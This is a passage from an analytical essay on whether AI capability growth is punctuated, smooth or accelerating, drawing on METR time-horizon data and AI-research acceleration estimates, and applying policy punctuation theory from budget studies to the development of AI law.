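| Level | 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,600 |

This growth has no period of stasis, because every doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. From far enough away, it still looks like a long quiet period followed by an explosion, much as the industrial revolution looks sudden on a timescale of millennia. The date at which the formula reaches infinity depends heavily on *b*. With the same starting growth rate, it moves from 4 years away to 8 if *b* is 0.25, and to 20 if *b* is 0.1. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before that date, when chips, energy or ideas run short.

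The model is worth taking seriously for AI because AI systems can do AI research. Economists commonly assume that research output rises with effort to some power λ, while ideas get harder to find at a rate β as knowledge accumulates. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *b* would equal λ − β, so growth would be hyperbolic whenever λ/β exceeded 1. Shah and colleagues summarise 2024 estimates of this ratio by Erdil and colleagues. For chess software it was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In other fields the middle estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The calculation is too optimistic because it ignores the computing power that experiments need. It also assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed, which is too pessimistic. Both an explosion and a fizzle remain possible on these estimates.

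### What time horizons show

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also found that exponential growth fitted data up to March 2025 much better than hyperbolic growth did. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The trend therefore shifted from rapid growth to even faster growth, with no stasis before or after the change.

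The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

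The longest horizons are the least certain. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The following month METR measured about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable, so the data are weakest at the horizons where hyperbolic growth would show most clearly.

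METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Work inside companies is also harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 per cent reliability and finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A burst of progress on well-defined tasks may be much smaller in ordinary research.

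### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded in November 2026 that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

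METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

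If AI did double the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth and its pace has not changed, efficiency has to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, doubling or tripling the pace of discovery takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. On her account, the feedback is heavily damped, and labour has to keep growing faster just to hold the new pace.

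Several growth models fit the same scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gets a good fit from a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

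The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suspects that AI assistance had little to do with the speedup in Anthropic's progress. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, with a roughly straight trend line before and after each change. Anthropic may have adopted the large-scale training of reasoning models later. The next year or two should help settle this, because hyperbolic growth requires Anthropic's slope to keep getting steeper, while late adoption would leave it at its new level.

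An industry's total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even when no company's does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, largely because Anthropic, which was growing faster, became a larger part of the total. Suppose one company earns 9 and triples its revenue each year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, though each company's growth rate stays constant. Progress at the capability frontier can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving laboratory overtakes a slower one.

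### The forecast record

A hypothetical example based on the Remote Labor Index illustrates Lewis's objection. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. Suppose the record then rose to 21 per cent in six months and to 41 per cent in another six. The gain would grow from 18.5 percentage points to 20, which would suggest that progress sped up. But the odds of success would rise about tenfold in the first six months and only 2.6-fold in the next six, which would suggest that it slowed down.

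Several well-known forecasters were too cautious about 2026. By March, Cotra thought her January predictions about software engineering were much too conservative. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz himself was surprised mainly that METR's finding surprised so many people, including METR. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the acceleration very unexpected. The most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that AI could replace human AI researchers before 2029.

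If progress were punctuated, trend forecasts should have been slightly too high most of the time and far too low on rare occasions. Forecasts that are repeatedly too low fit acceleration better. But these forecasts were all for the same year, so a single burst that year could have made them all too low.

Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI progress to accelerate, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If it doesn't, that would count against their estimate of the feedback, though growth could still be hyperbolic with a smaller *b*.

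### Observations that would separate the views

For a fair comparison, forecasters must choose the scale, the tests and the minimum size of a burst before they see the results. They should also correct for research effort and irregular releases, because both can create steps. In the table, "smooth" means steady growth on the chosen scale, and a residual is the gap between a result and the fitted straight line.

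| Observation | Punctuated progress | Smooth progress | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals from trend | Mostly small, with a few enormous changes from one period to the next | Small and without pattern | Above the line at both ends and below it in the middle |
| Flat stretches | Long, and still present in developers' internal results | Short, and absent from more frequent measurements | Increasingly short |
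| Clustering of advances | Large gains bunched between long gaps | Gains spread about evenly | Gaps between equal gains shrink steadily |
| Jumps shared across measures | Many measures jump at about the same time, including ones developers did not target | Jumps on single tests average out | Many measures steepen, with no common jump |
| Forecasts scored on later data | Straight lines do well in most periods and fail badly in a few | Straight lines do best throughout | Straight lines are repeatedly too low, and curves that steepen do better |

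## What the policy theory predicts about AI law

Political scientists have far more data on punctuated equilibrium than AI researchers do, because governments publish budgets every year. Their own explanation, policy punctuation theory, attributes both the long lulls and the bursts in policy change to limited attention and institutional resistance. Baumgartner and Jones developed the theory from case studies of American government.

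### From limited attention to sudden change

A legislature can concentrate on only a few issues at a time. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) argue in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that governments cope by leaving most issues to small communities of officials, committee members and interest groups. These specialists can handle thousands of issues in parallel, mostly out of public view.

Some of these communities become policy monopolies, in which an institution controls decisions and a simple, attractive image justifies its control. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical skill. Outsiders who accept the image have little reason to interfere, so the specialists make only small adjustments to policy, even though the problem may keep growing. The rules of government also make change harder, because a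 bill has to survive several votes and its opponents need to win only one.

Large change usually begins when an issue's image changes or the dispute moves to a new venue, meaning another body with the power to decide. The policy monopoly on nuclear power began to collapse after opponents spread an image of danger and environmental damage. Campaigners who lose in Congress can try a court or a state government. Newcomers to an issue mostly want change, and their arrival draws attention that brings in more newcomers, so a modest start can end in a major reform.

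American crime policy went through this process in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all peaked together, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. When public attention fades, the new rules and agencies often stay, and specialists take over again.

Attention is necessary for a large change but does not guarantee one, because opponents can still block or weaken a reform. A single case is therefore a poor test of the theory, which is consistent with a reform either passing or failing.

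### The evidence from budgets

Policy punctuation theory makes a testable prediction about the distribution of many policy changes taken together. It predicts that yearly budget changes will have a sharp peak of tiny changes, few moderate ones and fat tails. If governments adjusted smoothly to new information, the changes would form a bell curve instead. Researchers often measure this shape by its kurtosis, which is high when the peak is sharp and the tails are fat.

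Baumgartner and Jones's group found the predicted shape in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) reports the same shape in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. Budget increases were more punctuated than cuts in most of these countries, and local budgets were less punctuated than those at higher levels of government.

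They also proposed a power function, in which doubling the size of a change divides its frequency by a constant. If that constant were four, changes above 40 per cent would be a quarter as common as changes above 20 per cent. On a bell curve, changes beyond four standard deviations are about 700 times less common than changes beyond two.

The evidence for the power-law formula is weaker than the evidence for the general shape. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom worked on the 2009 study, warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that political scientists have often tested for power laws without enough rigour.

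Different measures of kurtosis can also rank governments differently. *Are All Budgets Punctuated?* (2006), a memo on 12 sets of budget data from seven countries, reports ordinary kurtosis, on a scale where a bell curve scores zero, and L-kurtosis, which depends less on a few extreme values. Spending by US states has the highest ordinary kurtosis of the 12, at 380, compared with 54 for Belgium. But Belgium has the highest L-kurtosis, at 0.61, compared with 0.40 for the states. All 12 have an L-kurtosis far above the bell curve's 0.12, which is strong evidence for fat tails. Other researchers prefer different measures altogether, and Workman and Thomas (2024) use local budgets in Appalachia to check how much the choice of measure changes the ranking.

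### What a distribution leaves out

Suppose 95 per cent of a budget's yearly changes come from a calm bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and 5 per cent come from a turbulent one with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Both curves centre on zero. The variance of the mixture is

0.95 × 2² + 0.05 × 20² = 23.8

so a single bell curve with the same variance has a standard deviation of about 4.9 per cent.

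| Size of yearly change, up or down | Mixture of calm and turbulent years | Bell curve of equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 65% | 32% |
| 5% to 10% | 2.1% | 26.5% |
| Over 20% | 1.6% | 0.004% |

In the mixture, nearly all the changes above 20 per cent come from turbulent years. About 5 per cent of years are turbulent, and about 32 per cent of those have a change that large, which works out to 1.6 per cent of all years. A change of that size therefore happens about once in 63 years in the mixture, compared with about once in 24,000 years on the bell curve.

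Shuffling the years would not change any figure in the table, so the distribution can't show whether turbulent years cluster, which a forecaster needs to know. Five turbulent years in a century could come in a row, with another turbulent year following four of them, or twenty years apart, with a calm year following each one.

Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They claim predictability only for the whole system, where they expect some punctuation to be under way almost all the time. The worked example shows how both claims can be true. A single budget category has a 1.6 per cent chance of changing by more than 20 per cent in any year, but among 60 independent categories the chance of at least one such change is 62 per cent. The researchers also admit that the theory has become vaguer as they have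 extended it to more kinds of decision.

The example raises a more serious problem. Its fat tails come only from a variance that differs between years, without any policy monopoly, limited attention or resistance to change. Its kurtosis is about 39 on the memo's scale, well within the range of real budgets. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* makes this objection more generally. It argues that fat tails in policy support the theory only if the inputs to policy follow a bell curve. The usual argument for a bell curve assumes that the variance of the inputs stays constant over time, and that assumption failed for the article's example of a possible input, a major public opinion survey question.

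This objection matters for AI because, if AI capability or adoption advances in bursts, even a government that responded in exact proportion would make law in bursts. Fat tails in the distribution of policy changes would therefore not be enough to show whether the bursts came from slow government or from the technology itself.

Defenders of the theory can reply by comparing stages of the same process. Each stage between noticing a problem and passing a law adds obstacles, so laws and budgets should be more punctuated than hearings, news coverage or newly introduced bills. Baumgartner and colleagues report this difference in American data. It is better evidence for resistance than the shape of the budget distribution alone.

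### The order of the years

In *How budgets change*, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) examined 3,699 yearly changes in US federal spending from 1947 to 2014 in chronological order. They defined a trend as four or more years of movement in one direction, ignoring any one-year reversal that the next year more than offset. By this definition, 65 per cent of the changes belonged to trends.

That figure is weaker evidence of order than it looks. About 64 per cent of the changes belonged to growing series. If each year's direction were drawn independently with those odds, about 40 per cent of changes would fall in unbroken runs of four years or more. Ignoring brief reversals would raise that share.

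The comparison of kurtosis is more informative. L-kurtosis was 0.58 for changes within trends and 0.57 for the rest, so long-term growth also included sudden jumps. Federal housing assistance grew from $326 million in 1954 to $147 billion in 1975, in 2009 dollars, with most of the increase in the last two years. Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, grew much more steadily, from $19 billion in 1967 to almost half a trillion dollars in 2014, so looking only for years of dramatic change would miss most of its growth.

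Robinson, Flink and King (2014), in *Organizational History and Budgetary Punctuation*, studied 18 years of data from Texas school districts and found that a recent punctuation raised the chance of another. They conclude that some organisations are prone to sudden change. As with the technical records discussed earlier, a long quiet spell is no sign that a burst is due. The finding also counts against an important part of the policy theory, the idea that pressure builds up behind slow institutions until they give way. If that were right, a punctuation should release the pressure and make another less likely for a while.

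*Corrective policy reactions* (Flink and Robinson, 2018) studied more than 1,000 Texas districts and found that large rises and large cuts went together far more often than expected by chance. *Do governments maintain major policy changes?* (Cambridge University Press) reports that districts tended to reverse a large change the next year, though not completely. Some of these reversals may not reflect changes in policy, since a district that makes one unusual purchase records a big rise and then a big cut. Still, they are a reason not to assume that changes a government makes in a burst will last.

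### AI law since ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew intense political attention to AI, which organisations worried about its dangers tried to use to pass laws. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) judged that the opportunity had been too small for their ambitions. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, had failed. President Biden's executive order on AI was then in danger, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but Leicht doubted how far its influence would reach. He thought the main success was the new AI safety institutes, government bodies that build expertise on advanced models.

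The policy theory fits this episode only in part. Attention rose suddenly, newcomers arrived and opponents blocked much of what the newcomers proposed. But most governments had very little law specific to AI, so they had little established policy to overturn. The European Commission had also proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted the proposal, although it did increase interest in rules for general-purpose models.

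AI's image changed more clearly in 2026, when it began to look like a threat to national infrastructure as well as a promising industry. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the Trump administration was abandoning a light-touch plan it had announced only a couple of months earlier. New models such as Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws quickly and cheaply, and some officials now wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug".

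So far, the response has not included a new federal law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Six companies later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

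In Europe, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay resembles the partial reversals in Texas. But the amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that make fake nude images of people.

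Someone who knew the policy theory in 2021 could have expected long neglect, a sudden rush of attention and many failed proposals. They could not have used it to predict that a chatbot would start the rush, that the EU would legislate before Congress did, or that Washington would choose a voluntary accord. The theory's prediction is loose, but it would have been wrong if legislatures had made moderate changes to AI law year after year.

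Even if we knew a crisis was coming, we could not be sure how much law would follow. Cavalieri (2025), in *The shape of the budget. European countries' public expenditure through crises*, found that the eurozone crisis led to clear budget cuts, while the COVID-19 pandemic seemed to have a negligible effect on the size of budget changes.

A crisis in one policy area can also push other issues off the agenda. Fernández-i-Marín (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, studied social, environmental and morality policy in 13 European countries from 1980 to 2013. Economic crises made large changes rarer in the areas furthest from economic policy, but more extreme when they happened. A recession might likewise make large changes to AI law rarer but more extreme, unless politicians blamed AI for it.

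### Too few laws to measure

AI law is too young for the test that political scientists run on budgets. Segal and Baumgartner say that measuring kurtosis takes several hundred observations, and one government has produced only four year-to-year changes since 2022. The 50 US states would supply 200, and the worked example would predict about three changes above 20 per cent among them. States also copy one another's bills and react to the same events, so their changes are far from independent. A decade without a change that large would reveal little, because a government that followed the example would have an 85 per cent chance of one.

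Laws also lack a common unit, whereas budgets are measured in dollars. There is no agreed way to decide whether the EU's ban on nude-image apps outweighs its delay of the high-risk duties. Percentages mislead when the starting point is close to zero, since going from one AI rule to five is a rise of 400 per cent. The 2006 memo excludes budget rises of more than tenfold, and a similar rule would exclude much of the early history of AI law.

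Counting bills, hearings and laws separately would avoid some of these problems. If resistance shapes AI policy, the yearly number of laws should change more abruptly than the number of bills. A researcher could test this across many legislatures without deciding how important each law is, though a convincing answer would still take years.

### Preparing without a date

A theory that gives no dates can still help a planner decide whether to prepare. Suppose that staying ready costs one unit a year and brings a benefit only when a change of more than 20 per cent arrives. In the worked example, readiness is worthwhile if that benefit is more than 63 units. Under a bell curve with the same variance, the benefit would have to exceed 24,000 units. Assuming fat tails can therefore justify preparation that would otherwise look wasteful, although nobody has measured these odds for AI law. Half the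 large changes in the example are cuts, so readiness also means being able to defend existing rules.

Governments have more reason to prepare when political attention fades faster than officials can write a good law. A government that starts work after an accident may have to use whatever draft is available, and the institutions it creates could last for decades.

Segal and Baumgartner describe how the Food and Drug Administration gained power in 1938, after deaths from an untested medicine, and again in 1962, after the thalidomide tragedy. Between those reforms, the agency built up its staff and the scientific case for stronger regulation, which helped prepare for the 1962 reform. The example is encouraging, but it is a single success chosen in hindsight, so it can't show how often such preparation fails to lead to reform.

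Leicht recommends building, funding and protecting expert institutions before the next opportunity, and leaving the most contested restrictions until the dangers are more tangible. He thinks pushing early has drawbacks. Rules against future harms impose burdens before they bring benefits, and the fight over SB 1047 created a coalition of opponents who can quickly organise again. Early warnings about AI-designed pathogens also led some officials to think the threat was more urgent than the evidence then supported, which damaged the credibility of those who gave the warnings.

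This advice depends on how AI develops. Leicht assumes the risks will grow fairly smoothly, so smaller harms will give warning of larger ones. He concedes that his argument is less persuasive if AI capabilities jump. In that case the first serious harm could be a catastrophe, and an early law might be worth passing despite its political drawbacks.

Some preparations are useful under either assumption. Staff who can test AI systems have work to do even in quiet years, whereas a draft bill goes out of date as the technology changes. Planners can also prepare for the years after a law passes, which may be easier to predict than the burst itself. *Post-Punctuation Policy Shifts*, a study of US state charter school laws from 1996 to 2014, found that changes after a major reform followed predictable patterns. For AI law, a sensible precaution is to have technical standards and trained inspectors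 ready well before the deadlines, so that a lack of them does not become a reason for delay.
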